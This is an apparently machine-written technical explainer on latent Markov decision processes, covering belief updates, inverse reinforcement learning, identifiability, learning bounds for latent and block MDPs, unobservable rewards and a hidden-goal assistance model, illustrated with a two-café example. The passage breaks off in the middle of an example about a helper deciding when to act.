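# Latent Markov decision processes: inferring hidden goals and hidden environments from behaviour

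## Decision processes with a hidden part

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that changes in response, partly by chance. Engineers use MDPs to control robots, economists to predict how people react to a new tax, and psychologists to describe how people infer one another's intentions. In the basic model, the agent knows its situation, what its actions can lead to and what it stands to gain. In real problems, some of this information is usually missing. A physician may not know which form of an illness a patient has, and a website's operator does not know what a visitor wants. The missing information is then a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the model that has to be inferred from what is observed.

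In the narrow sense, a latent Markov decision process is one in which the environment is hidden. Much the same mathematics applies when the environment is known and the hidden part is a person's goal, beliefs, or planning ability.

### The model with nothing hidden

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the immediate reward. The process is called "Markov" because both functions depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The expected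 total is the same if rewards are undiscounted but the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, so $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability of continuing.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for behaving; it gives the probability of each action in each state. Two quantities measure how good a policy is:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

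The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Each can be written in terms of the other, and for a finite MDP the resulting equations have exactly one solution. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state, so $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$.

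### When the state is out of sight

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) keeps all of this but hides the state from the agent. After each action $a$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$, where $s'$ is the state the action led to. In Kaelbling and colleagues' opening example, a robot in an office building may mistake a T-junction for a corner.

Such an agent needs a memory, and the right thing to store is a belief state: a probability $b(s)$ for every state, given everything seen so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$ the new belief is

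$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The agent works out where its action has probably taken it, gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

A corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, illustrates the formula. The third cell is the goal, which the agent would recognise, and the other three look alike. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it runs into an end wall, it stays where it is. At the start, the agent assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three ordinary cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is fairly sure that it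 is in cell four, even though it has seen only ordinary cells.

The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is useful for planning, so the agent can treat the belief as the state of a new, larger MDP that is fully visible, and plan in that. It does not need to plan separately for changing the world and for gaining information, because the same action can do both.

### One walk, four explanations

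Suppose a person leaves home at noon, walks to café A, finds it closed and goes on to café B, although there is a shorter road from home to B. An onlooker who sees the whole walk can still explain it in at least four ways.

The environment may have been unusual. Perhaps A is nearly always open at noon, so heading there was a good plan, but this week it is mostly shut without notice. Or the person may have wanted B all along and walked past A because they like that street, in which case the closed door made no difference. Perhaps A closes every Monday, which the whole neighbourhood knows but this person did not. Or the person did know, preferred B and disliked the detour, but went the long way out of habit or because they had not thought the route through.

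These accounts differ in which part of the model is unknown: the transition function, the reward function, the agent's belief state, or the rule that turns rewards and beliefs into actions, called the behavioural model or planner. To infer one of these, researchers commonly make assumptions about the other three, and their results depend on those assumptions.

People do consider such rival explanations. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed 40 people a map on which someone takes a long way round, past a closed noodle shop, and ends at a vegetarian café. Some wrote that he wanted noodles but found the shop closed. Another possible explanation is that he avoided the short route because it passes a doughnut shop he could not have resisted. Explanations based on false beliefs or preferences scored higher than those based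 on temptation, both among the participants and in a statistical model that covered preferences, beliefs and planning flaws together. Because the walker was fictional, this agreement is about which explanations are plausible and could not be checked against his actual motives.

A later version of the scene shows how much the interpretation of a path depends on the surrounding facts. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a walker heads towards a Japanese restaurant, reaches the room from which one can see whether it is open, then turns back and eats at a Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the path suggests a preference for Japanese food first and Chinese second. If it was open, the same path suggests no firm ranking. The paper's program used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how probable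 each step was under 20 candidate preferences, then applied the rules of probability to the results. It gave the "Japanese first, then Chinese" hypothesis a probability of 48.4% in the closed case and 0.3% in the open one. When asked directly for the final probabilities, GPT-4o alone gave that hypothesis 1.2% in the closed case.

### One closed day, in numbers

Inference about a latent variable $\theta$ starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, the probability of each possible value before the data come in. The likelihood $P(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the data $x$ if that value is the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each value after the data:

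$$P(\theta\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(x\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

Suppose two environments are equally likely at first. Café A is closed each day with probability 0.1 in the ordinary environment and 0.8 in the unusual one, and within each environment closures are independent from day to day. The walker finds A closed. The ordinary environment now has weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the unusual one 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the posterior probability of the ordinary environment is 0.05/0.45, or 1/9. If A is closed again the next day, this probability falls to 1/65; if A is open, it rises to 0.36.

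This is a small latent MDP (LMDP). *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines an LMDP as a set of MDPs from which one is chosen at random at the start of each episode, without the agent knowing which. The hidden index, here "ordinary" or "unusual", is called the context. Because the context stays fixed until the episode ends, an LMDP is a special kind of POMDP. The agent updates its belief over contexts as above, multiplying the old probability of each context by the probability that context gives to the latest state and reward, then rescaling.

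The belief matters because it changes what the walker should do. Suppose a meal at A is worth 10 points, a meal at B is worth 6, and the extra walk after a wasted trip to A subtracts 2. Trying A first is worth an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points in the ordinary environment and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 in the unusual one. On the first day, the two environments are equally likely, so trying A first averages 7.3 points, which is better than the 6 from going straight to B. After the walker finds A closed once, the average for the next day falls to about 5.7, so going straight to B is better if only that day counts.

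But a walker who goes straight to B learns nothing more about A. Trying A again lowers that day's expected score by about a third of a point. There is a 28% chance that A is open, and finding it open would raise the value of the next try to 6.7. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain is about 0.2 points for each later day, which outweighs the initial loss if at least two more days follow.

### Learning by acting and learning by watching

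The walker in this calculation learns by acting. The evidence comes from the world, and the walker partly chooses which evidence to collect. The walker learns nothing from their own choice of steps, because they already know why they made it. The belief formula for an LMDP therefore contains transition and reward probabilities but no term for the policy.

The system drawing the inferences may be an observer watching a person, animal or program, usually called the demonstrator. The observer's evidence is the demonstrator's actions, and interpreting them requires an assumption about how wants and beliefs lead to actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other in this way, by running a model of planning backwards from the action to the goal. In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behaviour is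 called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists studied the same problem separately as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they have converged on similar mathematics.

The two-café example also shows how an observer who ignores the walker's beliefs can mistake a change in behaviour for a change in taste. The walker tries A on Monday. On Tuesday, if only that day's lunch matters, the walker goes straight to B, even though A was worth 10 on both days.

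Perfect optimality makes a poor behavioural model, because an optimal agent in an MDP generally has one best action in each state and always takes it. A single departure would then have likelihood zero and would rule out the true reward function for good. Most work uses softmax choice instead:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}.$$

The agent takes better actions more often, but every action has some chance of being chosen. At $\alpha=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows its choices approach perfect maximisation. If one of two actions is better by one point, the agent takes it 73% of the time at $\alpha=1$ and 95% of the time at $\alpha=3$. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the agent values A one point above B or one point below. Seeing the agent choose A once raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73% at $\alpha=1$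 and 95% at $\alpha=3$, but leaves it at 50% at $\alpha=0$.

The randomness can be read as error or, as economists usually read it, as the effect of factors an outsider can't see. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person chooses optimally every time, but part of what makes an option attractive on a given day, such as a mood or an errand next door, is visible only to that person. If these unseen parts follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-like, and are independent across options and days, the choices look to an outsider exactly like softmax choice. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether the person makes mistakes.

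### What more data would settle

An observer can fail to learn what someone wants because they have watched too few walks. Three hundred lunches give much better evidence of a preference than three. Statisticians distinguish this problem from identification, which does not depend on sample size. Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, call two settings of a model observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all possible data. A hidden quantity is identified if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent settings, so that unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely.

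Softmax choice offers a simple case. Suppose an observer has watched the person choose between A and B for years, always with both cafés open and the person aware of it, and knows that they go to A 73% of the time. The softmax formula then implies that the product of $\alpha$ and the difference in value between the cafés is 1. The difference could be one point with $\alpha=1$, or half a point with $\alpha=2$. The product is therefore identified, but the difference alone is only partially identified, which means that unlimited data narrow it to a set with more than one member. If $\alpha$ is positive, A must be worth more than B, but the observer cannot determine by how much. Sometimes the data do not narrow the set at all. As Evans and colleagues note for their noodle shop, a person who does not believe that a place is open will behave the same way however much they like the food there.

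More walks of the same kind cannot help in these cases, but a different kind of data or a further assumption might. According to *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), identification always depends on the target quantity, the observed data and the assumptions. If we assume that $\alpha = 1$, the value difference is identified, but whether it is correct depends on that assumption. The same paper points out that an identified quantity may still be hard to estimate, as it is in our example when we observe too few lunches.

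A model can also be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its hidden quantities describes the true process. Suppose a person doesn't know A's opening hours and keeps turning up at a locked door, but the observer's model assumes that the person knows them. The model cannot represent this ignorance, so it has to attribute the visits to a liking for the walk, and every further visit strengthens that conclusion. A misspecified model can still predict behaviour well. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit: a model may forecast each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what the person values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat ambiguity and misspecification as separate problems for IRL and expect that, outside very narrow domains, neither will ever go away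 completely. They ask how far a behavioural model can depart from the truth before the inferred reward function is wrong too.

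## An environment drawn in secret at the start of each episode

The two-café example was a latent MDP with only two environments, and the walker knew in advance what each was like. An agent may face many more, and may have to learn what each is like. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, give the example of a robot without weather sensors that moves around a city. The day's weather changes the pavement, which changes the effect of the robot's movements.

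### The model and its relatives

In Kwon and colleagues' definition, an LMDP consists of $M$ MDPs that share $S$ states and $A$ actions. MDP $m$ has its own transition function $T_m$, reward probabilities $R_m$ and initial state distribution $\nu_m$. It is drawn with probability $w_m$, called its mixing weight, and stays fixed for all $H$ steps of the episode. The agent tries to maximise the expected undiscounted total reward over those $H$ steps, averaged over the MDPs with weights $w_m$.

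If the agent knows all of these numbers and lacks only the context, its belief $b_t(m)$ follows the same rule as the walker's, starting from the mixing weights and the first state $s_1$:

$$b_1(m)=\frac{w_m\,\nu_m(s_1)}{\sum_{k} w_k\,\nu_k(s_1)},\qquad b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,T_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\,T_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_k(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

The belief depends on the whole history of the episode, so the best policy usually needs memory, even though the agent can see the current state. An agent without memory, which uses only the state and the time step, can still achieve at least $1/M$ of the best possible total reward. At least one of the $M$ contexts must contribute that share, and the agent can follow the best policy for that context throughout. Rewards are never negative in this model, so the other contexts cannot lower the total.

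Several groups arrived at this model separately. Chen and colleagues list hidden-model MDPs (2012), contextual MDPs (2015) and multi-model MDPs (2021) among its names. The hidden-parameter MDP (2016) is the continuous version, in which the context is a set of quantities, such as the weight of a load, instead of a number from 1 to $M$. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) uses this kind of context for the parameters that govern how a patient's metastatic prostate cancer develops, which differ between patients and which the physician cannot observe. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) drops the assumption that the context stays fixed and models a hidden process that changes as the agent acts.

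Planning is difficult even when the agent knows every probability in the model. Finding the exact best policy for an LMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Some restrictions make the task easier. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) adds a hidden choice of environment to POMDPs whose transitions and observations involve no chance, and finds that planning in them remains NP-complete, a lower level of difficulty for which there is still no known fast method.

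Approximate planning is feasible when $M$ is small, because a belief over $M$ contexts is only a list of $M$ probabilities. A planner can lay a grid over the possible beliefs and compute a good action at each grid point. According to Kwon and colleagues, using a grid with spacing $\epsilon_d$ reduces total reward by at most $\epsilon_d H^2$. With a spacing of 0.001 and $H=30$, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a possible 30 points. But computing time grows as $1/\epsilon_d$ raised to a power proportional to $M$.

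### One paying sequence among 125

Suppose the agent doesn't know the probabilities either and has to learn them over many episodes, each with a new draw of the context. Kwon and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with $M$. Their proof uses an environment like a combination lock, with $M$ steps and exactly one right action out of $A$ at each step. The table shows the version with three equally likely contexts. "On" means the agent moves to the next step, and "out" means it is stuck in a dead end until the episode ends.

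| Context | Step 1, right action | Step 1, wrong action | Step 2, right action | Step 2, wrong action | Step 3, right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | out | on | out | 1 point |
| 2 | on | on | out | on | nothing |
| 3 | out | on | on | out | nothing |

If the agent takes the right action at step 1, it drops out in context 3, and if it takes a wrong one, it drops out in context 1. Two contexts are then possible at step 2, and whatever the agent does there, it goes on in one of them and drops out in the other. So whatever actions it takes, the agent drops out at step 1 in a third of the episodes, drops out at step 2 in another third, and reaches step 3 in the rest. It earns the single point only in context 1, and only after three right actions in a row.

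Five actions give $5^3=125$ three-action sequences, and 124 of them produce exactly the same statistics and no reward. Trying one of these rules out only that sequence, even if its first two actions are right. Dropping out carries information about the context, but the agent could use it only if it already knew which actions were right.

Two refinements turn this into the general bound. Replacing each step by a small tree of states gives the agent about $SA/M$ different paths per step instead of $A$ actions. And if the sure point becomes a coin flip that pays with probability $1/2+\epsilon$, while every other sequence pays with probability $1/2$, the agent has to repeat a sequence on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ times to notice the difference. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, an agent therefore needs on the order of

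$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. For $S=10$ and $A=5$, the term $(SA/M)^M$ is 625 at $M=2$, about 4,600 at $M=3$ and 100,000 at $M=5$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the denominator multiplies each figure by 100. Since the formula leaves out constant factors, these numbers show how fast the cost grows and do not predict the length of any particular experiment.

The bound is exponential in the number of contexts but not in the length of the episode, which makes LMDPs more promising than POMDPs in general. When all $M$ MDPs are deterministic, Kwon and colleagues show that about $(SA)^M$ episodes, times smaller factors, are also enough. In such an LMDP, if the same action in the same state has led to two different results in different episodes, the contexts must disagree there, and seeing one of the results eliminates at least one context. That can happen at most $M-1$ times in an episode, so the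 agent needs to track only a few informative events, however long the episode lasts. In 2021 it was an open question whether the same holds for stochastic MDPs.

### Contexts that come to light afterwards

The lock is hard because the agent never learns which context it was in. If it were told at the end of each episode, as when a laboratory result arrives after a treatment has finished, it could find the right actions one at a time. For example, if it dropped out at step 1 and then learned that it had been in context 1, it would know that its first action was wrong for that context. With five actions and three steps, it would find the whole sequence after at most twelve failures in context 1.

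Kwon and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for any LMDP. For each context, the agent records how often it took action $a$ in state $s$ and what followed. It uses these records to estimate the $M$ MDPs. Before planning, it adds a bonus to the reward of every action in every context, proportional to one over the square root of the count. The bonus makes rarely tried actions look better than they probably are, so the agent tries them. It still has to plan over beliefs, because the label comes too late to help in the current episode.

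The usual measure of success is regret. For each episode, one takes the expected reward of the best policy, or of the best that the planning method can guarantee, subtracts the expected reward of the policy the agent used, and adds up these differences over all $K$ episodes. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the regret of this algorithm is at most

$$HS\sqrt{MAN},\qquad N=HK,$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$, $A$ and $M$ are the numbers of states, actions and contexts, and $N$ is the total number of actions taken. Because $N$ stands under a square root, the average shortfall per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples. The number of contexts, which was an exponent in the lower bound, is now under the square root as well.

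### Contexts that differ at every step

Without labels, the agent has to guess the context from the episode. This works if the MDPs are separated, meaning that their probabilities differ enough. The strongest version of this condition requires any two MDPs to differ by at least $\delta$ for every action in every state. Kwon and colleagues measure the difference by summing the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half that sum.

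Strong separation is a demanding condition, and the two-café example does not meet it. Café A is closed with probability 0.1 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so the total variation distance between the two is 0.7 for a walker who goes to A, but it is zero for a walker who goes to B. The walker therefore has to weigh a good lunch against learning which environment they are in. Strong separation removes this conflict because it makes every action informative.

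Chen and colleagues show that an agent that picks the most probable context after $h$ steps is wrong with probability at most $M e^{-\delta^2 h/2}$. With two contexts, the error rate is therefore below 1% after 22 steps if $\delta=0.7$, and after 265 steps if $\delta=0.2$.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows each MDP. An agent that is still learning can't estimate the MDPs without knowing the contexts, or infer the contexts without knowing the MDPs. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to handle this problem. The agent starts with some estimate of each MDP and then repeats two steps. In the expectation step, it computes how probable the latest episode would be under each estimated MDP and rescales the results into a belief over contexts. In the maximisation step, it divides the episode among the contexts in proportion to that belief and re-estimates every probability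 from the new counts.

For example, suppose the walker currently estimates that A is closed with probability 0.2 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, and that the two environments are equally common. In a three-day episode the walker tries A every day and finds it closed, closed and open. This sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 in the first environment and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 in the second, so the walker's belief is 18% for the first and 82% for the second. The first environment's record gains 0.36 closed days and 0.18 open ones, and the second's gains 1.64 and 0.82, so each estimate moves towards the episodes it already fits best.

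EM can therefore settle on a wrong answer. In the extreme case where the two starting estimates are equal, EM splits every episode equally between the two records, which stay identical, and the agent never discovers that there are two environments. More often, EM ends in a local optimum, where any small change to the estimates fits the data worse, but a quite different set would fit better. Kwon and colleagues prove that EM achieves the same regret as learning with the true labels, but only for strongly separated MDPs, long episodes and accurate starting estimates. At $\delta=0.5$, the starting probabilities must be within about 0.001 of the true values, and a further logarithmic factor makes this requirement stricter.

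Their simulations suggest that EM can work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, though it still needs good starting estimates. They generated random LMDPs with $M=7$, $S=15$, $A=3$ and $H=30$, in which most actions earned no reward, and averaged the results over ten runs. When the agent received the true labels after each episode, it reached the best policy. EM with good starting estimates did equally well. With random starting estimates, EM ended in a local optimum and produced a worse policy.

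In a second set of runs, all with good starting estimates, the closer together the MDPs were, the more slowly their estimated probabilities approached the true ones, yet the policy improved steadily at every level of separation. Kwon and colleagues conjecture that a good policy requires only accurate predictions of what will happen in an episode, not accurate parameters.

### Starting estimates from predictions

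Kwon and colleagues obtain good starting estimates with a predictive state representation (PSR), which describes an agent's situation using only what the agent can observe. A PSR stores the probabilities of tests instead of a belief over contexts. Each test specifies a set of actions and the states and rewards that might follow, and its probability is the chance of observing those states and rewards if the agent now takes those actions.

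In the café example, with closing probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 and even odds at the start, A has a 72% chance of being closed after one closed day and a 23% chance after one open day. A walker can estimate both figures by counting, without any concept of an "ordinary" or "unusual" environment. If there were only one environment with independent days, the two figures would be equal, so the gap comes from the hidden context.

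With more contexts, the agent fills in a table for each current state, with one row for each test and one column for each short history that ends in that state. Given the history, the probability of any test is an average of its $M$ context-specific probabilities, weighted by the agent's belief in each context. Every column is therefore a mixture of the same $M$ underlying columns, and a standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, can find the space they span. This requires that none of the underlying columns be close to a mixture of the others, because small errors in the counts would then hide the difference.

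Once the agent can predict well, it examines its predictions near the end of long episodes, when the evidence has almost settled the context. A prediction for a given state and action should then be close to the transition probabilities of a single MDP. The predictions therefore fall into $M$ clusters, which give the starting estimates for EM. The agent must also match clusters across states, which is possible if the states are sufficiently connected. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) studies clustering without actions, where a learner only observes sequences and must sort them by the process that produced them. An observer faces the same task when sorting recordings of people with different intentions.

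Kwon and colleagues tried the PSR method on smaller problems, with $M=3$, $S=7$ and $A=2$. It used a million episodes of 4 steps to learn the predictions, already a lot for an environment with seven states, and 5,000 longer episodes for the clustering. It found good starting estimates when the contexts were well separated. It failed when the separation was below 0.2, mainly because the columns became too similar, as just described. Longer episodes make the context easier to infer, but they do not solve this problem, which requires still more data.

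### How long an episode has to be

Chen and colleagues removed the need for starting estimates in strongly separated LMDPs and asked how long an episode must be for learning to succeed. Their answer is a threshold. If an algorithm is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with a number of episodes that grows only polynomially, $H$ has to be at least of the order

$$\frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}.$$

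Their algorithm works once $H$ exceeds a slightly larger threshold, which also has the number of states inside the logarithm. It then needs on the order of $M^2S^4A^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The 2021 guarantee required episodes whose length grew as $1/\delta^4$. Halving the separation now increases the required length fourfold instead of sixteenfold.

The threshold is about the time it takes to recognise a context with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, so it is unsurprising that longer episodes make learning possible. The lower bound is harder to prove, because it requires showing that separation between contexts can be useless in short episodes. Chen and colleagues start with an LMDP that is hard to learn, such as the lock, and add an extra signal to each step. They split every context into many variants, each with its own signal frequencies, so that any two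 variants differ by at least $\delta$. They choose the frequencies so that, over a short episode, the variants of context 1 together produce almost the same signals as those of context 2. The LMDP is then formally separated, but the agent still cannot tell which version of the lock it is facing.

The threshold changes for LMDPs in which $N$ steps always reveal the context with certainty. Episodes of length $2N$ are then sufficient, and Chen and colleagues show that this is nearly the minimum, so an episode just long enough to reveal its context is too short. In their example with $n$ contexts, if episodes are $n$ steps shorter than $2N$, on the order of $A^{n-1}$ of them are required.

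Separation helps less with planning than with learning. When the model is known, a planner can compute a policy that guesses the context from the history of the first part of the episode, then plays the best policy for that context. The computing time is roughly $SA$ raised to a power of about $2\log(M/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$, and under a standard conjecture of complexity theory no method can do much better in general. An agent can therefore have enough data to learn a separated LMDP well but not enough time to compute a good policy for it.

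### Good policies without the contexts

All of these methods try to recover the hidden contexts, which is impossible for some LMDPs. Suppose every episode lasts two days, and the walker has tried café A on both days in many episodes. In the familiar model, the two environments are equally likely and A is closed with probability 0.1 or 0.8. It is then closed on 45% of days, and on both days in 32.5% of episodes. A different model produces the same figures if its unusual environment comes up in 36% of episodes and has closing probability 11/12, while its ordinary one has closing probability 3/16. No number of two-day records can distinguish these models, so the environments are not identified.

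The walker can plan equally well with either model, because both imply that after one closed day, A will be open the next day with probability 28%, and lunch on the second day depends on nothing else. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024) use the general form of this fact in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*. A policy's value is an average over trajectories, the full sequences of states, actions and rewards that an episode can contain. If two models give every trajectory nearly the same probability under a policy, they give that policy nearly the same value, with a difference of at most $H$ times the distance between the two distributions over trajectories. So it is enough to find any model that predicts trajectories correctly under every policy and use its best policy, whether or not the model's contexts resemble the real ones.

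Their algorithm keeps a set of all models that fit the data so far almost as well as the best one. It then searches for a memoryless policy under which two models in the set predict noticeably different trajectories, collects new episodes with that policy, and discards the models that no longer fit. When no such policy is left, the remaining models predict similar trajectories under every memoryless policy. A lemma shows that their predictions must then also be roughly similar under policies with memory, including the best policy, so the agent can plan with any of the remaining models.

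Two models can be compared on entire episodes without checking all $A^H$ possible sequences of $H$ actions. If episodes last three days, the two café models above no longer match, because A is closed three times in a row in 25.7% of episodes under one and 28.2% under the other. If any two models of this kind with two environments each agree on all three-day records, they also agree on records of any length. In general, if two models with $M$ contexts each differ, $2M-1$ moments of the episode are enough to detect the difference. The algorithm therefore collects its data by switching between earlier test policies at up to $2M-1$ points in an episode, sometimes with a random action at the switch.

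This was the first algorithm with such a guarantee for LMDPs in general, without separation, starting estimates or labels. It matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors in a loose sense. Both bounds are exponential in $M$ and polynomial in everything else, but the new one contains the factor

$$\left(M^4S^6A^4H^7\right)^{2M-1}.$$

For $S=10$, $A=5$ and $M=2$, this is $10^{30}$ before accounting for episode length, compared with 625 in the lower bound. With these sizes, the full bound is smaller than $5^H$, the number of possible action sequences, only when episodes have more than a hundred steps. The result establishes that long episodes do not by themselves make LMDPs intractable, but Kwon and colleagues list practical algorithms and a tighter bound as open problems.

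They also ask whether an agent could learn from existing data collected with an arbitrary policy, without the special switching. The hardness result in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026), which concerns data collected by a policy with memory, suggests that this would be hard for POMDPs. But LMDPs are a special case of POMDPs, so a result about the worst POMDPs need not apply to them.

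### Observations that reveal the state

An agent can handle some hidden variables without a belief. In a block MDP, the agent sees one of a very large number of observations, such as camera images, but only a few latent states determine what happens next. Each observation belongs to exactly one latent state. Many images may show the same room, but no image could come from two rooms, whereas in the corridor described earlier, three different cells looked the same. The agent must learn which room each image shows, and this mapping is the same in every episode. Once the agent has learned it, it can identify the room from the current image and needs no memory. In an LMDP, by contrast, an agent that knows the model perfectly still starts every episode without knowing its context.

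van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, show how cheaply an agent can learn the dictionary. (They call the observations "contexts", which is the opposite of the usage for LMDPs.) Their agent first acts at random for a while and groups together observations that lead to, and follow from, similar things. Afterwards it treats each group as one state and explores with bonuses, much as in the algorithm with labels. With $n$ observations and $T$ time steps, its regret is of the order $\sqrt{T}+n$, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the other sizes. The best earlier bound was of the order $\sqrt{T}+n^2$. For a thousand observations and a million steps, that is the difference between about two thousand and about a million.

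van Vuren and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in its dependence on $n$ and $T$ across the class of block MDPs they consider. The term $n$ is the price of the dictionary, and $\sqrt{T}$ is the price of learning how the latent states follow one another. The class has two restrictions. Random actions must reach all the observations reasonably often, and the latent states must behave differently enough for the groups to be visible in the data. The second of these is again a separation condition.

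### Rewards that no observation shows

The argument that a good policy does not require the true contexts relies on the rewards being part of the trajectory, so that an agent that predicts everything it will see also predicts its rewards. If the reward depends on something the agent never perceives, two models can predict the same observations but imply different best actions.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* illustrates this with a woman in Dominica who gives money to a charity that fights malaria in Africa. She wants to save a life but will probably never see whether she did. The essay also describes an extreme case in which two hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does, so no experience can favour either, but the best action is different under each. Suppose the right action earns one unseen point per step. Whatever the agent does, the points it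 misses under the two hypotheses add up to one per step, so under at least one of them its regret grows by at least half a point per step on average, for ever. A patient agent eventually finds the rewarded sequence in the lock, but more attempts don't help here.

One could replace the unseen reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed. This keeps the agent's expected total reward the same but changes the regret, which is now measured against an agent that knows how its observations will unfold but not what is valuable. The measured regret can therefore be zero while the agent continues to incur a real loss.

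The essay's remedy is to let the reward depend only on what the agent could observe by acting suitably, not on labels inside a model that make no observable difference. The essay proves that for every such reward (with some mathematical regularity) there is an experiment, meaning a way of acting that is sure to end, whose result gives the correct reward on average. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight may see every ball perfectly without knowing which metal is heavier, but it can weigh a ball to find out.

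Such experiments may have downsides. In another of the essay's examples, an agent shapes scrap metal inside a closed box and can check the result only by opening a shutter, which sets the machinery moving and ruins the piece. Asking a person whether the work is any good is also an experiment that has a downside. For environments whose states are visible and whose mistakes are reversible, the essay proves a regret bound, provided the experiment takes a limited time on average. The bound gets worse as that time gets longer.

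## A helper that does not know the person's goal

The hidden context in a latent MDP can be a fact about the world, such as the day's weather, or a fact about a person the agent is trying to help. A program that helps an office worker find files can see the folders on the disk and every click, but it does not know which folder the worker is looking for. Such a helper learns by watching, as an observer does, but it also acts in the same world as the person it watches.

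### The goal as the context

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls this situation a hidden-goal MDP. It has a set of states, a finite set $G$ of possible goals, a set of actions for the person, and a set of actions for the helper, which normally includes doing nothing. Each episode starts with a randomly chosen state and goal, and only the person knows the goal. The person and the helper then take turns acting until one of them reaches the goal. The rewards measure what is good and bad for the person, so the helper has no interests of its own.

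The model also needs the person's policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, the probability that someone with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy need not be good, but the helper has to know or estimate it. Once the policy is fixed, the person's actions are part of the environment's response to the helper, and the hidden-goal MDP becomes a latent MDP with one context for each goal.

Whenever the person acts, the helper updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability $b(g)$ of each goal by $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ and rescales.

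For example, suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals. At each junction, they turn left with probability 0.9 if they have the first goal and 0.2 if they have the second. After one left turn, the probability that they have the first goal is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. After a second left turn, it rises to 0.95. If the second turn is to the right instead, it falls to 0.36.

### Acting now or waiting

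A helper that waits will know more, but it may act too late to help much. Suppose the helper can carry the person's bags ahead to the first destination. If the person is going there, carrying the bags after one left turn saves them 4 units of effort, while doing it one turn later saves only 3. If the person is going somewhere else, they have to fetch the bags back, which takes 6 units of effort.

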